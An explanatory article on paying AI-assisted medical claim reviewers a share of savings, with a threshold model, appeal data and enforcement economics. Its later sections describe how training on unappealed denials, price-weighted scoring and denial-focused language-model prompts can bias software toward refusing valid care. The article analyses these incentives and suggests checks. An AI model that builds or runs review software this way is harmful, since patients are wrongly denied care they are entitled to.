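# Paying AI claim reviewers from the savings they produce: incentives, evidence and safeguards

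## How are outside claim reviewers paid, and why would a buyer pay them from savings?

Utilization review means checking whether medical care is necessary and covered, before or after an insurer pays for it. In the United States, insurers, employers and government agencies (the buyers) often hire outside firms (the vendors) to do this, and the vendors increasingly use artificial intelligence for it. Some vendors earn a fixed fee, while others receive savings-based pay, earning more when the buyer spends less.

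### The path of a request

Suppose a surgeon wants to operate on a patient's lower back, and the operation would cost the patient's health plan $20,000. The plan requires prior authorization, which means it will pay only if the surgeon gets approval before operating. Someone in the surgeon's office fills in the diagnosis and procedure code, attaches clinic notes and scans, and sends them to the plan's vendor through a web portal or by fax.

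Software often reads a coverage request first. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, summarized a survey of 93 health insurers for state regulators. His *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) lists insurers' uses of AI at this stage, such as checking that the medical record is complete, pulling facts out of scanned documents and comparing the record with clinical criteria. Software of this kind can then score the request, say from 0 to 100, for how likely it is to fail the coverage rules, and automatically approve requests that score below a set threshold. If the threshold is 30, a request that scores 12 is approved in seconds without anyone reading it. One that scores 45 goes to a nurse, who can approve it or pass it to a doctor working for the vendor. The doctor then approves it or denies payment.

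Since January 2026, federal rules have given many plans 72 hours to decide an urgent prior authorization request and seven days to decide a standard one, according to *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide from AcademyHealth, the professional society for health policy researchers. The rules cover Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes), plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people.

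If the answer is no, the surgeon can resubmit the request with the missing notes, appeal, try a cheaper treatment or give up. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 7.7 percent of them, roughly four million. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials and won 80.7 percent of the appeals, so appeals reversed about nine in every hundred denials. The 80.7 percent figure, called the overturn rate, doesn't measure how often the first decision was wrong, since people with strong cases appeal more and some appeals succeed because they include paperwork that the first request lacked. DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that in WISeR, Medicare's new programme of AI-assisted review, a provider can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting the claim.

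### Where software decides and where a person must sign

Insurers report using AI to approve prior authorization requests far more often than to deny them. Of the 76 companies in Humphreys's survey that sell individual health plans, 52 reported using, planning or exploring AI for approvals, and nine did for denials. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include fairly ordinary statistical models. In the same memo, the share in production was 29 percent for prior authorization, the lowest of ten business areas. DataSpring, which surveys health plans about their paperwork, found that 44 percent of medical plans used AI for prior authorization in 2025.

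The law pushes the same way. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) collects the main rules:

- California lets only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional make the final decision on medical necessity.
- Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it.
- Nebraska forbids insurers to deny, delay or change care on the strength of AI output alone.
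- Texas goes furthest and bars AI from making adverse decisions on medical necessity at all, leaving it administrative support and fraud detection.
- For Medicare Advantage, a federal rule in force since January 2024 requires review by a physician or another professional with the right expertise.

Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) reports a similar promise from the insurers' trade associations that human medical professionals will keep reviewing any denial an automated system recommends. Most of these rules concern denials and leave software largely free to approve on its own.

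### Before treatment, before payment, after payment

A vendor can also check the same operation later. In pre-payment review, the vendor examines the surgeon's bill after the operation but before the plan pays. In a post-payment audit, the vendor looks for money to take back from claims the plan has already paid, perhaps years ago. The industry calls both "payment integrity".

Who is harmed by a wrongful refusal depends on when it happens. Wrongly refusing prior authorization can delay the patient's operation or prevent it. A wrongful refusal after the operation usually hurts the hospital or surgeon, who may not be paid for work already done.

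It also affects how much reading people do. Much audit work involves little medical judgment, such as looking for duplicate bills or for patients whose other insurer should have paid. Performant's (2025) handout on its audits for New York's Medicaid programme describes one type of review that uses the data alone, with no person reading the medical record. Its example is a claim that Medicaid paid although another state plan covered the patient. A database match can identify that kind of error, but it can't determine whether a patient needed back surgery.

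### Four ways to pay the vendor

The table applies each form of pay to the $20,000 operation. The amounts are invented.

| Way to pay | Example | If the vendor approves | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per case | $40 for every request reviewed | Earns $40 | Earns $40 |
| Reimbursement of costs | The vendor spends $2 million a year on staff and software, and the buyer pays it back | No difference | No difference |
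| Contingency fee | 10 percent of each sum recovered or not paid | Earns nothing | Earns $2,000 |
| Risk contract | The vendor gets $50 million for a year of back care, pays $46 million in claims and keeps $4 million | Has $20,000 less in its budget | Keeps the $20,000 in its budget |

Medicare traditionally paid contractors by reimbursing their costs. *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, contrasts this method with the contingency fees that Medicare had begun paying its recovery auditors, who received a percentage of what they collected and no other funding.

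Contingency fees and risk contracts both tie a vendor's pay to savings, but they differ in how much the vendor can gain or lose. Under the risk contract in the table, the vendor has the whole $20,000 at stake, ten times the contingency fee. But if the patient gets worse and needs a bigger operation next spring, the risk vendor may have to pay for that operation too, provided the contract's budget includes it. The contingency vendor would keep its $2,000 and owe nothing for the later operation.

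Claims-audit firms are normally paid a percentage of savings, as far as public documents show. The clearest figures are in the annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026) of Claritev, which was called MultiPlan until 2025. Percentage-of-savings fees brought in $118.4 million of the $118.9 million in revenue from its payment and revenue integrity business in 2025, though part of that business recovers underpaid Medicare premiums for insurers rather than auditing claims. Across the whole company, which makes most of its money by reducing bills from doctors and hospitals outside an insurer's network, such fees were 84.0 percent of revenue, down from 89.7 percent in 2023. Monthly fees per covered employee made up another 9.3 percent.

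Performant Healthcare's *Form 10-K* (2025) gives no such split but calls the company's revenue model "generally success-based". The company's revenue was $123.0 million in 2024. Government contracts can look similar. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy & Financing's *Contract Amendment #2* (2025), which extends a Medicaid audit contract with Health Management Systems, lists the maximum contract amount for every year from 2022 to 2026 as "Contingency Based" instead of a dollar amount.

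This evidence covers only two companies and one state, not the whole market. Cotiviti, for example, is privately held and files no comparable annual report, though it says it serves all 25 of the largest national health plans and identifies and corrects about $10 billion in spending a year. The firms covered here also mostly check bills, so their figures are not evidence of how buyers pay for prior authorization. Medicare, however, began paying technology companies a share of savings for that work in January 2026, under WISeR.

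### Savings compared with what?

To pay a vendor a share of the savings, the buyer has to calculate them. Savings are the difference between what the buyer would have spent without the vendor, called the baseline, and what it actually spent. Nobody can observe the baseline directly.

The problem is smallest when the review happens after payment. If a plan paid $20,000 and the vendor shows that another insurer owed the money, the plan recovers $20,000, though it may have to pay it out again after a successful appeal.

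Savings are harder to measure when a claim is reviewed before payment. Claritev measures them against the amount the provider billed, which is often an opening price that the plan might never have paid in full. The company also sometimes has to credit fees back to clients, because a client didn't use a discount or because its own count of the savings on the same claims differs from Claritev's estimate.

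Savings from a refused request are even harder to measure. Suppose the plan refuses the $20,000 back operation and pays $3,000 for physiotherapy instead. It has saved $17,000, but if the patient has the operation the following year anyway, the plan has mostly just delayed the expense. Review also deters some requests, because doctors know that someone is checking. AcademyHealth considers this deterrence the largest effect of prior authorization, but it produces no denials or appeals to count. A buyer that counts only denials will therefore miss most of the savings, while one that counts the whole drop in requests may pay the vendor for a decline that would have happened anyway.

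Buyers can instead set a baseline for total spending, in which case the fee depends largely on the spending forecast. For example, a plan might spend $100 million on back care one year and $98 million the next, after hiring a vendor for 10 percent of the savings. If the contract assumes that spending would have grown by 6 percent, the savings are $8 million and the fee is $800,000. If it assumes 3 percent, the savings are $5 million and the fee is $500,000, even though the vendor made the same decisions.

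The best estimates come from comparison groups. AcademyHealth describes a study of Medicare's prior authorization rule for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides, which compared states that had the rule with similar states that did not. Spending on the rides fell by 77 percent and total Medicare spending by 2.4 percent per patient per year, with no worsening in the study's measures of health and access. Few contracts will have a baseline this good, and even a good baseline measures only money. In a study of Medicare drug plans by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, also in AcademyHealth's guide, about half of the patients whom a restriction kept off a drug took no drug at all. The plan saved money on each of them, whether or not they needed the medicine.

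### The case for paying from savings, and the basic objection

The most obvious reason for a buyer to sign such a contract, despite that uncertainty, is that it owes nothing if the vendor finds nothing. The buyer also needs no upfront budget, which matters to a public agency that would otherwise have to fund auditors before they recovered any money. Performant's *Company Fact Sheet* (2024) advertises both minimal upfront cost and a "budget independent" service. The vendor takes on the financial risk instead, paying for its own staff and software before it receives any revenue from the contract. In its annual report, Performant warns investors that new contracts involve long set-up periods before they bring in revenue, and the company lost $9.9 million in 2024.

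The other reason is that a contingency fee motivates reviewers to search for waste. A reviewer paid $40 a case earns the same for five minutes' work as for an hour's, so the fee rewards speed. A reviewer whose costs the buyer reimburses loses no money if it finds no waste. And there is waste to find. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are bandage-like wound products, went from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted the products through review, spent about 93 percent less on clinically similar patients, according to AcademyHealth. That comparison supports review in general, regardless of who does it or how they are paid, but it also suggests how much a payer can lose when nobody has a strong reason to look.

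Performant's annual report adds that its objectives "are aligned with those of our clients", because it earns only when they recover money. This is fair as far as money goes, but a health plan also owes its members the care it has promised to cover, and the fee doesn't depend on whether they receive it. AcademyHealth points out that the savings from prior authorization go to the insurer, while patients and doctors bear the delays and paperwork.

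The basic objection to contingency fees is that a vendor can earn as much from a wrongful denial as from a correct one. A wrongful denial is a denial of a claim or request that met the coverage rules. At a 10 percent fee, refusing the $20,000 operation earns the vendor $2,000 whether the surgery was pointless or the patient fully qualified. American hospital and physician associations raised this objection to Medicare's recovery auditors from early on and asked for fixed pay instead.

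A vendor can answer that it earns fees only on correct findings, as Performant's fact sheet does. In practice, a finding counts as correct until somebody overturns it. In Medicare Advantage, appeals leave about 91 of every 100 denials standing, and some of those are wrong. AcademyHealth cites a 2022 federal audit in which 13 percent of the denials reviewed were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Those insurers pay their reviewers in various ways, so the 13 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of contingency fees. Still, it means that a vendor paid per denial could collect fees on a fair number of wrongful denials without anyone noticing.

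A flat fee doesn't reward accuracy either. The vendor gets its $40 for a careless approval or a careless denial, and it may still lean towards denials if it thinks they will get its contract renewed. Savings-based pay adds a direct incentive to deny, because the vendor earns money only when it refuses a claim.

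## How does a share of the savings move the line between approval and denial?

A vendor's incentive to deny claims under a savings-based fee depends on the size of the claim payment, the vendor's percentage, the cost of refusing and the chance that an appeal overturns the refusal. A small model combines these factors. It treats review as a single decision to approve or deny, and leaves out the nurse and the doctor for now.

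### Where the line should be

Suppose a patient requests a $4,000 procedure. Nobody can be sure whether the request meets the coverage rules, but the vendor's software estimates the chance that it fails them. If it fails them, a denial saves $4,000 that the plan shouldn't spend. If it meets them, a denial wrongly deprives the patient of care worth, say, $10,000 to them. The plan still keeps its $4,000, so the net harm is $6,000.

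If ten such requests each have a 50 percent chance of failing the rules, denying them all would save about $20,000 and do about $30,000 of harm, so the reviewer should approve them. At 70 percent, denying them would save $28,000 and do $18,000 of harm, so the reviewer should deny them. The savings and the harm are equal at 60 percent.

In symbols, S is the payment at stake, H is the net harm of a wrongful denial, and p is the chance that the request fails the rules. Denial is in the public interest when

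pS > (1 − p)H

or, rearranged, when p is above the threshold p* = H/(S + H). Here that is 6,000/10,000, or 60 percent.

H, the net harm of a wrongful denial, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If H is $36,000 because the patient ends up in hospital, the reviewer should be 90 percent sure before denying the claim. In a post-payment audit, H may be only the $1,000 of staff time that all parties spend on the dispute, which lowers the threshold to 20 percent.

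### Where the vendor's line is

Suppose the vendor's share, f, is 25 percent, so that a denial earns it $1,000. Under the contract's clawback, the vendor loses that fee if an appeal reverses the denial. Denying also costs $100 more than approving, because a doctor has to read the file and someone has to write the letter and answer the surgeon's calls. Call this extra cost c. Let r be the chance that an appeal reverses a wrongful denial, and assume for now that correct denials always stand.

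The vendor keeps its fee unless the denial was wrongful and an appeal reversed it, which happens with probability (1 − p)r. It therefore gains from denying whenever

fS[1 − (1 − p)r] > c

If patients and doctors appeal 10 percent of wrongful denials and win 80 percent of those appeals, r is 0.08. When the vendor denies a request that certainly meets the rules, it keeps its $1,000 fee 92 percent of the time, or $920 on average. After the $100 of extra cost, it makes $820, while approving the request would have earned it nothing. Since even this denial is profitable, all denials are, and the vendor's threshold is zero. A correct denial earns $900, so the clawback lowers the average profit from a wrongful denial by only $80.

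Better appeals raise the vendor's threshold for denial only modestly. With these figures, it stays at zero until appeals reverse 90 percent of wrongful denials, and it is about 5 percent when they reverse 95 percent. Even if appeals reversed every wrongful denial, the vendor would gain from denying any request with more than a 10 percent chance of failing the rules. If a request has a 20 percent chance of failing, the vendor expects $200 in fees and spends $100, so it gains $100. The public loses $4,000 on the original figures.

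The $6,000 harm in that last comparison is too high when an appeal succeeds, because the patient still gets the care. If the remaining harm is $1,000 from delay and paperwork, the right threshold falls to 20 percent. The vendor's 10 percent is still too low, but by much less.

A clawback is weak because it takes back the vendor's gain without adding a penalty. A vendor caught in a wrongful denial ends up only $100 worse off than if it had approved the request. Only a penalty on top of the lost fee, large enough to account for the wrongful denials that nobody appeals, would raise the vendor's threshold to the public's.

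Cutting the vendor's share doesn't solve this either. With r at 0.08 and a share of 2.5 percent, no denial of a $4,000 request is profitable, because the fee only covers the extra cost. At 2.8 percent, every denial is profitable. Only a share in the narrow range between them would reward both denying bad requests and approving good ones, and a share that worked for $4,000 procedures would be wrong for $20,000 operations. At the original 25 percent, the vendor has no financial reason to deny a request under $400, however clearly it fails the rules, but has a reason to deny practically every request above about $435, whether or not it meets them.

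### What the real appeal figures change

The 10 percent and 80 percent were assumptions, but they are close to the actual figures for Medicare Advantage in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. That report also covers traditional Medicare. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest numbers, drawing on figures that federal rules required insurers to post for 2025. For care after a hospital stay, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes two reviews by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covering 19 insurers in June 2024.

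| Requests | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | KFF |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | KFF |
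| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | Not required | 67% | Unknown | KFF |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | Not required | 47% | Unknown | KFF |
| Affordable Care Act plans, largest insurers, 2025 | Not required | 43% | Unknown | KFF |

The fall from 80.7 to 67 percent in Medicare Advantage isn't necessarily a trend, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers. Those insurers denied 12 percent of such requests, compared with 14 percent in Medicaid managed care and 18 percent in Affordable Care Act plans. The new rules don't require insurers to publish how many denials people appealed, which is the model's most important missing input. If people appealed one in ten, appeals would reverse about 5 percent of denials in Medicaid and 4 percent in Affordable Care Act plans.

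These percentages count all denials, correct ones included, whereas r covers only wrongful ones. Since patients with strong cases appeal more often, r is probably higher than the table suggests. The federal audit that AcademyHealth cites found that 13 percent of denials were wrongful, which gives a rough ceiling. If every successful appeal in 2024 corrected a wrongful denial, appeals would have corrected 9.3 of the 13 wrongful denials in every hundred denials, and r would be about 0.71. The true figure is probably well below that, since some appeals succeed on new paperwork, and the calculation combines data from different years. If wrongly denied patients appealed no more often than anyone else and always won, r would be 0.115.

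Even at 0.71, the vendor earns about $190 by denying a request that certainly meets the rules. If its share were only 10 percent, the same denial would earn about $14, and a slightly more expensive review process would turn that into a loss.

Skilled nursing is the hardest row to interpret because the published figures don't show how often the denials that were never appealed were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, r is only 0.18. If everyone with a good case appealed, r is close to 1. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from June 2026, concludes that some patients were refused necessary care and raises concern about the people who never appealed.

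Overturn rates also depend on who hears the appeal. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts its star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes for each plan. KFF suggests that an insurer may therefore overturn a denial it could have defended. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace plans have no automatic second review, which may be one reason for their lower overturn rates. Rates also vary widely between insurers, from 14 to 86 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. With equal numbers of appeals, the same clawback clause could cost a vendor six times as much in fees at one insurer as at another.

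Medicare's WISeR programme uses a clawback of this kind. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states that a vendor gets no fee for a denial overturned on resubmission or appeal, and may have to repay a fee it has already received. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like, which should push r well above the 1.8 percent in the table. The vendor pays to handle every resubmission, and a clinician has to review every denial, so c is higher too. If c were $300 instead of $100, the vendor's threshold would rise above zero once r passed 0.7, and would reach 30 percent if every wrongful denial were reversed. The value of r in WISeR was still unclear months after the launch, when a letter on the website of the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a member of Congress, included a request to CMS for the programme's appeal rate.

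### The same problem in machine learning

Programmers who build classifiers, the kind of software that sorts cases into categories, know this problem as cost-sensitive classification. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets it out with a table of what each decision costs or earns in each situation. For the $4,000 request the table looks like this:

| Decision | Request fails the rules | Request meets the rules |
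|---|---|---|
| Deny, for the public | +$4,000 | −$6,000 |
| Deny, for the vendor (r = 0.08) | +$900 | +$820 |
| Deny, for the vendor (r = 1) | +$900 | −$100 |
| Approve, for either | $0 | $0 |

Elkan's formula for the best threshold gives 60 percent for the public's row and 10 percent for the vendor's row with perfect appeals. The formula works only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one. Elkan shows that when this condition fails for one kind of mistake, the best policy is to label every case the same way. In the vendor's row with r at 0.08, denying beats approving whether or not the request meets the rules, so the vendor's best policy is to deny every request.

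Elkan also warns against confusing a missed gain with a penalty, because every entry in the table must be measured from the same baseline. A clawback makes this mistake easy. The vendor feels the loss of a $1,000 fee, but compared with approving the request, it has lost only the $100.

The threshold is often a setting that someone chooses after the software has learned to estimate probabilities. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives 50 percent as the usual default and warns that this is probably wrong when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Someone can move the threshold from 60 percent to 10 without retraining the software or deciding to refuse valid claims. A manager who tried several settings and kept the most profitable one would make that change without looking at any patient's file. EviCore, a large review firm, has used an adjustable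 threshold.

### A flat fee errs the other way

If the vendor instead receives a flat $40 per request, denying still costs it $100 more than approving but no longer brings in extra revenue. The vendor does best by approving everything, which amounts to a threshold of 100 percent. Approving a request that has a 90 percent chance of failing the rules costs the public $3,000 on average, which is $3,600 of wasted spending minus the $600 of expected harm that approval avoids.

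Laws that require a doctor to sign denials but let software approve claims on its own add to this tilt, because they raise c. That may be justified to protect patients, but it gives a flat-fee vendor even less reason to look for waste. The tilt reverses if denying is cheaper than approving. A vendor that can send a form letter about missing notes without reading the file saves money by denying the claim, and a flat fee does not remove that incentive.

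Approving a request can also cost less than denying it for a vendor paid a share of the savings. A vendor that can't yet process denials has, in effect, a very high c. Shortly before WISeR began, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. EFF, a digital rights group, obtained the record through a lawsuit.

Under a risk contract, f is 100 percent, but the vendor also bears part of H if the same budget has to pay for the patient's later treatment. This raises the vendor's threshold only for harm that leads to a medical bill while the contract lasts. The patient's pain doesn't affect the threshold, nor do bills that arrive after the patient has changed plans.

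### Why vendors don't deny everything

The model describes the direction in which payment influences decisions, but it leaves out several other influences. Taken literally, it implies that vendors with a 25 percent share refuse nearly every large request and flat-fee vendors approve every one, but neither happens. Medicare has traditionally reimbursed its contractors' costs, yet traditional Medicare refused 22.9 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024, by KFF's count. That is three times the Medicare Advantage rate, but it covers a short list of services that Medicare already suspected of overuse. WISeR's vendors also approve many requests, although they earn nothing from doing so.

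Contract renewal is probably the vendor's most important reason to avoid wrongful denials. Suppose a vendor expects $5 million in profit from future years, and each wrongful denial raises the chance of losing the contract by one in 10,000. Each wrongful denial then has an expected cost of $500, and the vendor still profits from denying a request that certainly meets the rules. If the increase is one in 5,000, the expected cost is $1,000, denying that request no longer pays, and the vendor's threshold rises to about 17 percent. But this assumes that the buyer notices wrongful denials and objects to them. A buyer that sees a savings report every month and hears from an angry patient twice a year may well renew its contract with the vendor that denies the most.

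Lawsuits and bad publicity have a similar effect, since they are rare but large losses. Concern for reputation discourages carelessness less here than in most businesses, because the patients and doctors harmed by a careless vendor can't switch to another one.

Professional duty matters most in the clearest cases. A salaried doctor who gets no part of the fee has little reason to sign a plainly wrongful denial, so the real threshold is unlikely to be zero. On a borderline file, where two honest doctors might disagree, duty gives less guidance and the software's recommendation may decide the outcome. EFF points to research showing that such recommendations influence the people who review them.

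Appeals also reverse some correct denials, which the model leaves out. This makes all denials less profitable and so raises the vendor's threshold, but it discourages correct denials as well as wrongful ones. If appeals reversed both kinds at the same rate, the clawback would give the vendor no reason to distinguish between them. An insurer that grants every appeal to protect its star rating could bring the two rates close to equal.

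Buyers can also add penalties for poor accuracy. In WISeR, CMS can end a vendor's participation for inaccurate decisions, and it reduces the fees of vendors with low quality scores. According to records EFF obtained, that reduction is only 5 to 10 percent. A 10 percent cut would lower the fee in the example to $900, and the vendor would still earn $728 by denying a request that certainly meets the rules. Termination is a larger threat if the vendor believes CMS would carry it out.

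### What economists learned about paying enforcers

Economists studied a similar problem with police and prosecutors in the 1970s. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed discouraging bribery by letting private firms catch offenders and keep the fines. An officer on a fixed salary and an offender facing a $10,000 fine can both gain from a $5,000 bribe, but a firm that collects the whole fine has no reason to accept less.

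Enforcers could also lose money under Becker and Stigler's proposal, because a firm that failed to get a conviction had to pay the defendant's legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, note that Becker and Stigler also considered making enforcers post a bond, a deposit forfeited for misbehavior. A clawback has no equivalent of the legal expenses rule or the bond.

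Landes and Posner (1974) replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private firms would enforce the law too much even if they never made a mistake. Governments set high fines partly so that they can spend less on catching people, since a $1,000 fine deters theft even if few thieves are caught. A profit-seeking firm that keeps the $1,000 would spend money to catch more thieves, which defeats the purpose. This part of the argument fits claim review poorly. A vendor with a 25 percent share would spend at most $1,000 to stop $4,000 of waste, so it may well search less than the buyer would like.

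Their discussion of mistakes fits much better. A private enforcer, they write, earns its money per conviction "regardless of the actual guilt or innocence of the accused", so it could invent offences or prosecute the wrong person. Yet they doubt that this would happen more often than under public enforcement. Someone telling the truth usually gets more out of each dollar spent on a case than someone who isn't, so framing the innocent would normally be a bad investment. A private firm would also worry more than a public prosecutor about the cost of losing.

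That defence relies on a trial, in which the enforcer has to prove its case before it gets paid. In claim review, a denial stands unless the patient or the doctor challenges it, and in Medicare Advantage nearly nine in ten denials go unchallenged. The vendor can collect its fee without having to justify its decision. So Landes and Posner's argument is much weaker here, even if they were right about courts.

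Polinsky and Shavell took up the problem again with rewards that the state can set at any level. High rewards make bribery less attractive but make framing innocent people more attractive, so the best reward may be fairly low. They also concluded that enforcers who frame innocent people should pay the highest possible fine. That would be harsh for a vendor that decided an uncertain file wrongly, but their point that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence applies well to claim review. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people expect to pay $200 anyway, breaking the law costs only $800 extra. Similarly, if a vendor refuses proper requests almost as often as improper ones, a doctor gains little by following the rules.

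The fee can also weaken deterrence. *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010) describes a "strategic effect" in which a firm with a monopoly on enforcement has a reason to hold back, because catching more offenders leaves fewer to catch. A vendor that handles all of a plan's requests is in that position. If a vendor paid per denial explained the coverage rules so well that doctors stopped sending bad requests, the plan would save a great deal of money but the vendor would earn almost nothing.

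## Which other parts of an AI review system can follow the fee?

Besides setting the threshold, the vendor decides what its software learns from, which requests get a closer look, how strictly to treat missing paperwork, what the human reviewer sees and which test a new version has to pass. Each of these choices can raise or lower the number of denials, and they are usually harder for outsiders to inspect than a threshold.

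Most of the public evidence on such choices comes from insurers' own systems. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Medicare pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep what they don't spend on care, much as a vendor does under a risk contract. Their documents are good evidence of how companies build software when they profit from denials, but weaker evidence about contingency fees. The documents mostly cover 2019 to 2022, and a later letter from the subcommittee to CVS (2026) notes that large insurers now say they are reducing the burden of prior authorization.

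### What the software learns from

A model that scores requests learns from old cases, and someone has to decide the right answer for each one. Past decisions are the easiest to use because the company already has them. CVS, for example, used its own requests from 2017 and most of 2018 to train a model that predicts whether an inpatient stay will be approved. A model trained on past decisions repeats the habits of earlier reviewers. If they wrongly refused one in five rehabilitation stays, it will give valid rehabilitation requests worse scores. This can happen however the vendor is paid, but a vendor paid from savings has less reason to correct it.

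A vendor could instead train its software on denials that survived appeal. If the vendor counts denials nobody appealed as correct, the software partly learns which patients and doctors don't appeal, and the vendor can profit from that under a clawback. In the previous section's example, the request is for $4,000, the fee is 25 percent and denying the request costs the vendor $100. Refusing a valid request would lose the vendor $50 on average if it came from a hospital that gets 95 percent of its wrongful denials reversed, but would earn the vendor $850 on average if it came from a small practice that gets only 5 percent reversed.

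Insurers have explored predicting appeals. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) that were likely to end in an appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision early, which would be a good use of the prediction. CVS planned its own model in 2020 but never used it. The documents don't show either company refusing people because they were unlikely to appeal, so that danger is an inference. An outsider could check for it by comparing denial rates on similar requests from providers who appeal often and providers who rarely do.

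When a model is trained on dollars saved, its score depends partly on price. A $30,000 request with a 10 percent chance of failing the rules has an expected saving of $3,000, while a $2,000 request with a 90 percent chance has one of $1,800, so the expensive request ranks higher even though it is better supported. That may be a sensible way to decide which requests to examine, but it becomes a problem if the reviewer treats the score as evidence against the patient. UnitedHealthcare openly included money in a model for deciding which requests to approve automatically. The model used a service's current denial rate, its potential for fraud and waste, and the labour that an automatic approval would save. An outsider with access to such a system could change only the price on a test file and see whether the score changes.

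### The missing answers

Denials also leave gaps in the data. When a plan refuses an operation, nobody finds out how the patient would have done with it, and most refusals are never appealed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this problem in criminal justice and in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases, including medical testing and financial auditing.

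The distortion can be large. Using the Medicare Advantage figures for 2024, a company would estimate that about 81 percent of denials were wrongful if it tested its software only on appealed denials, but about 9 percent if it counted every unappealed denial as correct. The 2022 federal audit, which covered an earlier period, found 13 percent.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns patients in intensive care after cardiac arrest, warns that testing a model only on cases with known outcomes gives biased results. In simulations for *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), almost every method did worse when the training data had outcomes only for cases that a person had let through. The exception was a model that predicted the human decision, which is recorded for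 every case. This makes it tempting to train models to predict past decisions, even though those decisions may be wrong.

The gap can widen when a vendor retrains its software on its own results and counts unappealed denials as correct. Suppose the software leads reviewers to deny 20 of 100 valid requests, and appeals reverse two of those denials. The next training set then includes the other 18 as correct denials. The insurers' documents don't show this loop.

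One remedy is to ask experts. In the cardiac arrest study, clinicians estimated what would have happened to patients whose recovery nobody could observe. A vendor could pay independent doctors to re-read a random sample of unappealed denials. Under savings-based pay, though, the vendor would be funding a study that can only lower its fees. A buyer can at least ask how the vendor labels a denial that nobody appealed.

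### Which requests get a closer look

Savings-based pay rewards sending reviewers expensive requests that have a good chance of being denied. CVS's estimates from October 2022 show how large this incentive can be. Automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient reviews would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per review. Its 225,000 denials of such requests had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 per denial. Earlier that year, CVS had set aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A 2019 presentation described a project to automate approvals and focus on procedures with a "significant" probability of denial. CVS put the project into use in 2020 for a limited group of procedures.

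Buyers, too, should want reviews to focus where waste is likely. But by reviewing more requests in those areas, a company can deny more care without raising its denial rate. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests that CVS put through prior authorization rose by 57.5 percent, while enrolment rose by about 40 percent. At a constant denial rate, that would mean roughly 12 percent more denials per member. To detect such an increase, an outsider needs the number of denials per thousand members for each service, as well as the denial rate.

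Paperwork rules can also increase denials. In April 2022 naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company that handled post-acute requests, gave staff a script for calls from providers and told them not to guide callers or give them answers. The stated goal was to get the appropriate patients to the appropriate level of care. The rule may have stopped staff from coaching callers to say the right words, or it may have turned valid but badly documented requests into denials. The documents don't show which. They also describe an effort in the other direction, an online checklist that made it less likely that naviHealth staff would have to ask for missing information later.

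A vendor paid per denial has a reason to deny an incomplete request instead of phoning the surgeon's office for the missing information, unless it loses the fee when the surgeon resubmits. Outsiders can check how many denials cite missing information and how many of those requests are approved once the information arrives.

### What the reviewer sees, and for how long

A vendor that uses a language model could ask it to list the coverage criteria that a request fails, or to set out the evidence for and against each criterion. The first instruction will tend to produce reasons for denial even when the notes contain strong evidence against those reasons. The insurers' documents include no such instruction, so this too is an inference. An outsider could test for this by putting equally strong evidence for and against approval in a file and checking which evidence appears in the summary.

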